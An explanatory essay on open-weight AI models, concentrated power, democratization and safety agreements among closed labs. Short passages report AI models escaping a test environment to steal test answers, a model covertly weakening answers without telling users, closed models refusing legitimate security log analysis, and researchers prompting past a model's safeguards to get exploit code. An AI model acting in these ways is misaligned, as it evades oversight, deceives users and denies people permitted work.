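# Open Weights as a Safeguard Against Concentrated Power, and the Suspicion of Safety Agreements Among Closed Labs

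## Open weights, closed labs and the agreements in dispute

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude instead keep their best models on computers they control and sell access over the internet. Since Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, American, European and Chinese developers have regularly published open-weight models. By the summer of 2026, the strongest of these came close to the frontier, the most capable models in existence at a given time.

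Some people regard open weights as a safeguard against concentrated power. They reason that whoever controls advanced AI can decide what everyone else may do with it, so a few firms or governments should not hold that control. Many of them distrust the safety agreements that large AI companies make with one another or ask governments to set up, because they suspect that such agreements can also serve to keep rivals out.

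### What a download allows and what it rules out

A language model turns text into numbers and runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions. It multiplies them by other numbers called weights, or parameters, which are random at the start of training. The training program has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. By the end, the weights encode nearly everything the model can do, and they can be saved in a file.

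Anyone with that file and enough compute (the chips and computing time needed to train and run models) can run the model. The amount of compute needed varies a great deal. Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more specialized chips to run it. An ordinary user would therefore use K3 through a company that hosts it. The marketplace OpenRouter listed seven such providers on the day the weights came out.

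Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without telling its maker, study how it works internally, and alter it, most often by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. The maker also cannot take the model away. Customers of closed models can lose access, as they did in June 2026, when a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A government could forbid people to use a downloaded model, but it could not make the copies stop working.

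Open weights also make misuse harder to prevent. A closed lab, meaning a developer that keeps the weights of its best models private and sells access to them, can read incoming requests, block an account, add a filter the day after somebody gets around the old one, or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of this for copies running outside its own service. A company that hosts an open model can still monitor its own customers, but a customer who objects can switch hosts or rent machines to run the model. Fine-tuning, which can teach a model a new subject, can also teach it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

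Both sides generally accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but they disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic, the large lab most skeptical of open weights, holds that published weights are very hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter organized by Microsoft, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse.

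Open source requires more than open weights. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Nathan Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds open models, reserves "open source" for developers who publish the training data and code along with the weights, as the Allen Institute's OLMo project does. With the weights alone, a user can change a model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Many releases fall in between, and their licenses also vary. Some let anyone use and resell the model, while Kimi K3's license requires a separate agreement with Moonshot from any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and avoids the term "open source".

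Distillation also makes the distinction between open and closed models less clear. It means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, so that the weaker one learns to imitate the stronger one's answers without the same expensive training. A closed lab that sells its model's answers can therefore lose part of its lead even if it keeps its weights secret. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over competitors who distill a closed lab's model against its terms of use, and sometimes publish the weights of the result.

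### What the agreements ask of their members

People use "safety agreement" for arrangements that range from a mailing list to a halt in development. The least demanding is an agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded nonprofit. Its director told a congressional subcommittee in June that it has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 they signed an agreement to tell each other about flaws in their models (such as prompts that defeat the safeguards), attempts to steal or tamper with them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in biological weapons or hacking (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). Members give up some secrecy about their own weaknesses but otherwise build and sell as before.

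Testing before release also takes time. By May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements to examine unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the White House showed companies a more extensive but still voluntary procedure. It gives officials 30 days with a model before release, during which the developer limits its own employees' access, keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the procedure covers only closed models. The next day, Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials had told the industry they might extend it to open-weight models.

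On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a common standards body that would take over deciding what counts as safe enough. He modeled it on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, which is funded by the industry and supervised by a federal regulator. Developers would at first submit their most capable models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, any model, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis wants the body to have a board with an independent majority and seats for industry, government and open-source representatives, and to be able to coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grow. Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead favors a federal agency that can block a release, and Sam Altman of OpenAI favors an international forum that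 certifies countries and companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which compares the three plans, points out that the big labs already have the lawyers and security teams for such a process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

The most demanding kind is a pacing agreement, in which developers, alone or with governments, slow or cap the advance of the most capable models. It demands the most because each developer must hold back the models it competes with. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported that Anthropic called on June 4, 2026, for a globally coordinated temporary pause or slowdown.

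An open-weight developer can join any of these agreements, but after it releases a model's weights, it can fulfill only some of the duties.

| Agreement | What the developer can still do after release | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety information | Report flaws it learns of and receive reports from others | Repair copies that people have already downloaded, or see most of the misuse |
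| Testing before release | Test the published model further, as anyone else can | Withdraw the model if a later test goes badly, or vouch for altered versions |
| Common standards body | Remain a member and submit its next model | Bring downloaded copies up to a standard that has since risen |
| Pause or cap | Stop training and releasing new models | Stop others from running the published ones or training them further |

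An open-weight developer therefore has to keep most of its promises about a particular model before it uploads the weights. That can leave little time, as it did with Kimi K3. Moonshot offered the model through its own service on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27. On July 23, the British and American government testing institutes published a joint evaluation that found its hacking abilities well below those of other frontier models. If they had found the opposite, Moonshot would have had four days to change its mind. Pacing agreements face a further difficulty, because a developer that never signed can start from weights that somebody else has published.

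### The summer of 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 brought these questions to Washington. At the launch, Moonshot said K3 trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but beat every other model it had tested. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that in blind comparisons by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites. American companies were already turning to Chinese open-weight models because they cost less.

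Within days, parts of the Trump administration were again discussing how to restrict Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) traces the idea back a year. Officials had then considered putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would cut off American access without a license. They had also considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared the plans would harm innovation blocked them. This time, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition." Sacks has long warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry, or part of it, shapes public rules to serve its own interests.

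The administration settled on a narrower complaint. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through covert, large-scale distillation, but called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over covert distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described this distinction as a way to act against Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general.

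That same week, on July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, to steal the answers to a security test they were taking. Both camps could cite the incident. Supporters of open weights could point out that the models were closed and that a leading lab had not noticed in time. Their opponents could argue that it showed what a capable model might do if nobody could switch it off. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the logs of the attack, commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds, so its staff used open models they could run themselves.

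The open letter followed on July 24. Its signatories argue that open weights let many organizations build on advanced models, and that the resulting competition keeps the gains from AI from ending up "in a few hands." They also argue that relying on a small number of closed models is a safety risk, because these models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and because it creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers. They ask policymakers to widen access to compute, to avoid "premature restrictions on open models," and not to treat distillation as theft in itself. They say little about political power and focus mostly on customers, startups and researchers.

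Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, and Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. A company's business is a fair guide to its position, according to the same article. Nvidia, for example, sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them. By August 2, 235 companies had signed, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Moonshot had published K3's weights on July 27, as promised.

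On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier." They warned that AI may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." These tools would make it possible to slow development later, but the signatories did not ask anyone to slow it now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy researcher who had spoken to many of them and found that they did not want a pause.

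The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. A little under half worked at Anthropic, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The staff who signed were therefore hardly acting against their employers' wishes. One OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, said that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust issues.

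The administration did not ban Chinese models. After an outcry from the technology industry, it turned to making American models more competitive, according to New York Times reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans on Chinese AI*. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, as of mid-October, the administration had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

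Axios' *AI's manifesto war* described the July statements as a clash between people who fear concentrated control and people who fear that dangerous abilities will spread too fast. It also covers an essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, arguing for wide access. The signatories don't divide neatly into those two groups. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and endorsed the pacing statement. Google and Meta signed the letter, and senior people at both signed the statement. Evidently one can want both open weights and a way to slow AI development, yet Sacks and others still see the closed labs' calls for safety rules as an attack on competitors. Is the argument that open weights protect against concentrated power sound? If it is, does it justify treating safety agreements among closed labs as regulatory capture or as a cartel, meaning a deal among competitors to limit output, quality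 or competition for their own benefit?

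## What it means to democratize AI

Supporters of open weights often say that publishing them democratizes AI, usually meaning that more people get to use it. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that researchers mostly use the word the same way. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found four meanings in how AI companies use the term: widening who can use AI, who can help build it, who shares in the profits, and who has a say in decisions about it. Open weights help a lot with some of these aims and hardly at all with others.

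### Use, development, profits and governance

Democratizing use means making AI cheap and easy enough for many people to use. Stability AI promised that its image generator Stable Diffusion would let billions of people make art within seconds, and published a version that runs on consumer graphics chips. With open weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a model without an account, and nobody can cut them off. A phone can run a small model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal.

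Large models are harder to spread. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) points out that only a few organizations can currently supply the compute, further training, deployment and oversight these models need. In Mozilla's survey of roughly 1,400 developers, the most commonly named challenge was the cost of infrastructure or compute, at 27%. Wide use of a model as large as Kimi K3 would therefore also require cheap hosting or publicly funded computers, and in some regions better internet connections.

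Democratizing development means helping more people take part in designing and building AI. In the BigScience project, which the French government funded and Hugging Face coordinated, more than 1,000 volunteers spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Outsiders can fine-tune an open-weight model, but building its successor is harder. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, compare this with open-source software, where anyone can copy a project's code and take it in a new direction, as Apple did when it built the core of macOS on other people's code. They argue that nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3 that way, because Meta kept the training data to itself. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none came with the training-data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known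 definition of open source, asks for.

People who adapt a model also inherit its faults. In *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Lin warns that when many organizations build on the same base model, the same groups of people may get the same bad result from all of them. To democratize development more fully, a developer would have to publish data and code as well as weights. People who can't program would also need a way to influence the design.

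Democratizing profits means spreading the money that AI earns. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, has said it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would bind themselves in advance to give away part of their profits in any year when those profits exceed a substantial fraction of the world's economic output, such as 1%. Open weights help to the extent that a business can build on a free model and keep what it earns. Some licenses limit this, including Kimi K3's, with its $20 million threshold, and Meta's for Llama 3.2, which excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta agrees. Releasing a model also doesn't share the developer's other profits or pay the people whose writing and pictures went into the training data. Governments would need to do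 that through taxes, or companies through binding pledges and payments for data.

Democratizing governance means giving more of the people AI affects a say in decisions about it. San Francisco, for instance, banned its police from using facial recognition and required public input before the city funds, buys or uses surveillance technology. Someone who downloads a model's weights gains real control over how to run their own copy, but no say in whether the developer should have built the model, which safeguards it needs, or whether to release it. Those decisions call for legislatures and regulators, or for newer bodies such as citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people hear from experts and deliberate before making recommendations.

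### Five hard cases

Many AI systems are democratic in one of these ways and undemocratic in another. The table compares three imagined cases with two real ones.

| Case | Who can use it | Who can change it | Who earns from it | Who makes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free closed chatbot with a billion users | Anyone the company accepts | The company | The company | The company |
| Open weights from a firm whose chief alone decides on the next release | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone can fine-tune it, but only the firm can rebuild it | The firm, and others as far as the license allows | Each holder for their own copy, the chief for the next version |
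| Closed model under an elected body | Whoever the body admits | The company, within the body's rules | The company, unless the body decides otherwise | Voters, through their representatives |
| Apertus, a Swiss public model | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone, though rebuilding it takes a supercomputer | Anyone | The public institutions that build it |
| Speech models for te reo Māori | Whoever the license allows | Whoever the license allows | Hardly anyone, as there is almost no market | A broadcaster, with the recordings staying in the communities' hands |

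If use were the only measure of democratization, the free chatbot would be the most democratic of the five, far ahead of an open model that needs 64 specialized chips. Zuckerberg proposes something close to a free chatbot in his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He asks whether superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, will be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or will empower everyone. Part of his answer is a free personal agent for billions of people, with extra computing time sold by auction. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects that people with such an agent would still depend on Meta for the model, its updates and its rules, and might be unable to move what the agent had learned about them to a competitor. In the auction, an advertiser could outbid a researcher studying a rare disease. These objections are fair, and they apply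 to any free closed service.

Meta's history comes close to the case of the chief who decides alone. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Meta then changed course, according to *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026). On August 10, 2026, it returned to open releases with Muse Glimmer, which *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) describes as a lightweight model that can run on a personal computer. Throughout, anyone who had downloaded a Llama model could keep using it but had no say in whether Meta would release a successor.

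Zuckerberg has since promised to share part of that decision. Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Serious Insights welcomes the change but points out that a corporate board is no substitute for independent public oversight. The board's new power also concerns safety and does not oblige Meta to publish a model that meets the criteria.

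The closed model under an elected body is hypothetical, and the nearest experiments are much weaker. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about its technology. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the results, found that the teams shared several unspoken assumptions, and suggested that other forms of participation might have to come from outside the industry. Meta has run forums with Stanford researchers to collect views on generative AI from people around the world. Lin asks whether companies will follow such advice when it doesn't suit their plans. A body with binding powers would remove that doubt. It could also forbid most people to use the model, and the ban would still be democratic in the governance sense. The body's weak point would be its electorate, since a body elected by one country would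 set rules for users in all the others.

Apertus goes furthest in opening up development. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and first released it in 2025. They published the architecture, weights, training data and training recipes, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. The data cover more than 1,000 languages, and 40% of the data are not in English. The languages include Swiss German and Romansh, according to Swiss AI's *About Apertus*. Version 1.5 came out on July 24, 2026, the same day as the open letter on open weights. CSCS (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider, and that Bajour, a Basel news outlet, has built a tool on it for searching years of cantonal parliament transcripts.

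*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that democratizing large language models is illusory because they take immense effort to design and produce. Apertus is at least a partial counterexample, since it shows that a public institution can build such a model and release everything needed to rebuild it. Still, three researchers lead the project, and Swiss voters influence it only indirectly. One of the three, Imanol Schlag, says that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies." Ticino no longer needs a commercial provider for its translations, but anyone who needs frontier abilities still has to use another model.

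Te reo Māori, the Māori language, has almost no commercial market, but a local broadcaster in northern New Zealand builds speech models for it. Mozilla reports that the license on the recordings keeps them with the communities that gave them. If the broadcaster published the recordings, any company could train a product on them without asking, and the communities would lose their say. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that society produces data jointly and should therefore own and manage it collectively. The Māori license does something like this on a small scale. The communities gain control of AI by restricting access to their recordings, which is hard to reconcile with the view that democratization means openness.

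### Who decides what counts as open

Whether the Māori models count as open source depends on details of the license. The Open Source Initiative, a standards body, in effect decides whether a community's restrictions make its project less open. It requires that anyone be allowed to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without permission. Limiting what outsiders may do with a model would therefore disqualify it, but withholding the recordings would not by itself, because the Initiative does not require developers to publish all their training data.

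*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of power over the agenda of open AI. Large technology firms, standards bodies and platform owners have most of the influence over what "open" means. Whoever controls the data, chips and common software tools decides what outsiders can do with a release. Developers also build their own values into a model, and its users inherit them. For example, users found that the open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek avoids talking about Tiananmen Square. Fine-tuning can change some of this, but it takes skill and money, and users have to notice the problem first.

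The same paper reports on a workshop with people from universities, nonprofits, government and industry. They disagreed about whether openness is a goal in itself or only a means to other goals, whether more openness matters if people can't make use of it, whether openness should be mandatory, and whether it is enough without rules on how people use the models. The workshop shows that people who take openness seriously can want incompatible things from it, though a single workshop can't show how common each view is.

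Companies benefit when nobody asks which meaning of "democratize" they have in mind. Lin calls this "democracy washing", in which the label makes a practice sound so admirable that people stop examining it. The AI Now Institute traces the label's appeal to open-source software, which arguably did decentralize power, and complains that people now assume the same of AI. Atkinson (2025), a former lawyer for the Allen Institute, argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open developers use talk of democratization to seek legal exemptions that closed developers don't get, while the dominant companies stay dominant. He objects to how people use the argument, which leaves open whether a particular release does any good.

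### Access, permission and democracy

In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues argue that wide access to something is not always good and is not what makes a society democratic. Their example is a laboratory kit containing uranium that American parents could buy for their children in the 1950s. They value democracy as a fair, free and equal way of making collective decisions on matters of public concern. By that standard, publishing a model's weights doesn't democratize AI, because it distributes a product without the public deciding anything.

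In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) raises a different objection, to the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that this call for participation answers no real demand for legitimacy and duplicates existing institutions. In his view, participation also takes a great deal of time and money, which creates injustices of its own, and it can lead the public to overlook moral problems. He also thinks it is the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices that prompt people to ask for it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

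Lin replies that Himmelreich has a thin kind of democracy in mind, mainly elections and vote counting, in which a majority can outvote the people an AI system harms. Small, randomly chosen groups that deliberate with expert help may do better, though Lin admits that somebody still has to choose their questions and act on their answers. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, answer eight similar skeptical arguments while granting that democratization may have drawbacks. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* accepts the worry about the burden on citizens and proposes indirect democratic oversight as a middle way, so that they would not carry all of it.

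If Himmelreich is right, elected governments and their agencies can make many decisions about AI models without mass participation. Access is not his subject, but this would mean that releasing the weights is not the only practical way to take these decisions away from a few companies, even though the public can't vote on every model. Government control is only reassuring if the agencies work for the public, and Lin cites research suggesting that American policy often favors industry and the rich.

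Supporters of open weights can accept much of this and reply that not needing permission is valuable whether or not it is democratic. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, says of the Māori broadcaster, the cassava farmers and the Swiss consortium, "None of them asked permission." Someone who can use a tool only as long as its owner allows it has a reason to stay on good terms with the owner, even if the owner has never refused them anything. Political philosophers call this kind of dependence domination. A canton that runs its own translation model doesn't depend on an owner in this way. Most supporters of democracy also think a newspaper shouldn't need majority approval before it prints something. The freedom to publish limits what a majority may do, and people value it partly for that reason.

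This reply seems right but incomplete. It justifies open weights as a liberty, and liberties have limits when their use endangers other people, as with the uranium. They are also worth more to people who can use them, in this case those with chips and engineers. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* accepts that closed AI gives too much authority to a few private actors, but argues that access alone does not make anyone responsible for what happens. It proposes partial openness, which could include access for regulators and researchers and a duty to disclose harms.

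### When access and collective decision conflict

Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, defended open release by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world." But Stability AI was also unelected, and when it published Stable Diffusion, it made an important decision for everyone else, including people who would later find fake pictures of themselves. No parliament could have reversed that decision.

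Giving the public a say over AI can also conflict with giving everyone access to it, because the public may decide to restrict access. Democracies already limit access to some medicines and regulate laboratories that handle dangerous materials. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which people could also use to find new poisons. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using the tool themselves. If only licensed users could run it, everyone could still have the medicines, with much less danger.

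Seger and colleagues conclude that governance should take precedence over the other three aims, since wider access is good only if it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. They suggest saying "broad accessibility" instead of "democratization" when a speaker means only that everyone can have something. Lin would accept "democratization" as long as people say which meaning they intend.

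The case for putting governance first is strongest when a release could seriously harm people who never chose to use the model. A government can later lift a needless restriction, but nobody can undo a release. The case is weaker for an ordinary model, where the same reasoning would let a majority take away a harmless freedom simply because it wanted to. The case also assumes that restrictions will work. Meta at first gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers and others it had approved, but somebody leaked them a week later. When Google withheld the code for a technique that imitates artistic styles, one person reproduced the technique in 11 days and published the result.

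A closed lab's decision to keep its weights private is just as unilateral as a decision to publish them, and the public usually has no vote on either. But a legislature could later reverse only the first, by ordering the lab to open its model. It is far from obvious which legislature that should be. When Moonshot, a Chinese company, published Kimi K3's weights, people in every other country had to live with a decision their own governments had no part in.

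## Concentrated power and the argument for open weights

Publishing a model's weights is a single decision that a lab cannot reverse, but a lab that keeps them private continues to decide who may use the model, for what, and with which safeguards, for as long as it sells the model. Supporters of open weights usually have these continuing decisions in mind when they warn about concentrated power, a state in which a few actors can decide what others may do with AI without being answerable to them. Two older ideas each capture part of this worry. Economists measure how much of a market a few sellers hold, and political philosophers ask whether one party can interfere with another at will.

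### Market concentration and domination

Competition authorities usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares. Suppose that three AI companies hold 40, 30 and 18 percent of a market and that twelve small ones hold 1 percent each. These shares are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow:

40² + 30² + 18² + (12 × 1²) = 1,600 + 900 + 324 + 12 = 2,836

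Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones. The twelve small companies together hold 12 percent of the market but add only 12 points. Scores range from close to zero, for a market with many small sellers, to 10,000, for a market with one seller.

Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and the invented market is well above that. Such concentration is not illegal in itself, but the authorities use the threshold to judge mergers. They presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The increase is twice the product of the two firms' shares. If the companies with 30 and 18 percent merged, the index would rise by 1,080, and the companies would have to rebut the presumption. If the largest company bought one of the small ones, the index would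 rise by only 80. The current thresholds date from 2023, when the authorities returned to figures they had first used in 1982, and the second Trump administration has kept them, according to The Global Legal Post.

The index works well for its purpose, but it leaves out much of what worries supporters of open weights. Six equally large labs would score 1,667, which is below the threshold, yet if all six refused the same kind of request, customers would have nowhere else to buy. An index based on revenue would also miss models that people download and run at home, because they bring in no sales.

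The other idea is domination, the kind of dependence that a canton avoids by having its own translation model. The best-known modern account of it is in the philosopher Philip Pettit's book *Republicanism* (1997). In his account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if it never does. In his standard example, a slave whose kind master never gives a harsh order has a more pleasant life but is still not free.

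Pettit does not count all interference as domination. A law restricts people, but if they can contest it and share control over those who make it, nobody is imposing it on them at will. People can also escape domination by leaving. A baker who refuses to serve someone has little power over them if another baker works across the street. A less concentrated market can therefore reduce domination, because customers usually have more places to go. But having several sellers helps only if they behave differently and the customer can tell when to switch.

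### Two events in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that within hours, critics were sharing a paragraph from Fable's 319-page safety document. When Fable detected a request about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it would deliberately give a weaker answer without telling the user. For requests about hacking or biology, by contrast, the user saw a notice and a less powerful model answered.

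Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic said the limits kept it from speeding up the actors most willing to break its terms. The day after the launch, it apologized and promised to make the limits visible, but it did not drop them. Willison would have preferred that it drop them.

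Several critics saw the policy as a matter of power. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research while holding back others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities slows science.

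The policy would not have changed the concentration index, at least at first, because no customers switched providers. Howard's complaint suggests a slower effect, in which a leading lab stays ahead by hampering rivals who might catch up. The 0.03% figure doesn't rule that out, since the affected requests came from the people most likely to build a competing model.

Domination describes the episode much better. Anthropic could weaken answers at its own discretion, and the secrecy made leaving harder, because customers who don't know that an answer has been weakened have no reason to switch. Public criticism was a real check and forced a change within a day. But the critics knew about the policy only because Anthropic had disclosed it, and the company still decides what Fable will help with. Many of the critics would grant that Anthropic has good intentions, but those don't rule out domination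 any more than the master's kindness does.

Still, the comparison with a master is imperfect. Companies often openly decline to sell a service, and a researcher who now sees the refusal can try OpenAI, Google or an open model. Switching had a drawback, since the business professor Ethan Mollick found Fable better than nearly every other public model he had used "by a considerable margin." Many customers could accept that drawback, however.

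Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* reports that, by several accounts, it was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

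The letter contained no details of the security concern. The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified some software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if those tests are right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could easily get from other models.

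Two weeks into the shutdown, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to "certain trusted partners," according to Fortune (2026). On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the result as an ad hoc regulatory environment. OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request.

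The concentration index doesn't capture this event either, because the government was not one of the sellers. The event is also a more complicated case of domination than the hidden limits. American voters have some control over their government, but the foreign users whom the order targeted had none. At the same time, a government that learns of a dangerous flaw may need to act before it can explain itself. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts."

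Someone running a downloaded model in June would have kept access to it. But the same control that let the government shut down Anthropic's model also let Anthropic repair it. The company ended the dispute by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

### From OpenAI's founding to Zuckerberg's essay

The argument that AI should be spread widely to keep anyone from having too much power is older than the dispute over weights. When OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015, as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, they wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely." *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text that day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words. The version now on the company's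 website lacks the word "safely" (OpenAI, 2015). The founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world, but they made no specific promise about trained models.

Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave the political reason for this openness in an interview that year. He thought the best defense against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have "AI superpower." People working on AI safety disagreed about this. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) called it reasonable to fear that a few people would create AI with general human abilities and decide its values, but asked which parts of AI research should be open and which closed.

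Krakovna also pointed to a thorough analysis of the consequences, Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (*Global Policy*, 2017). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used "openness" to mean the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He judged openness by its effect on two problems: getting very advanced AI to do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good.

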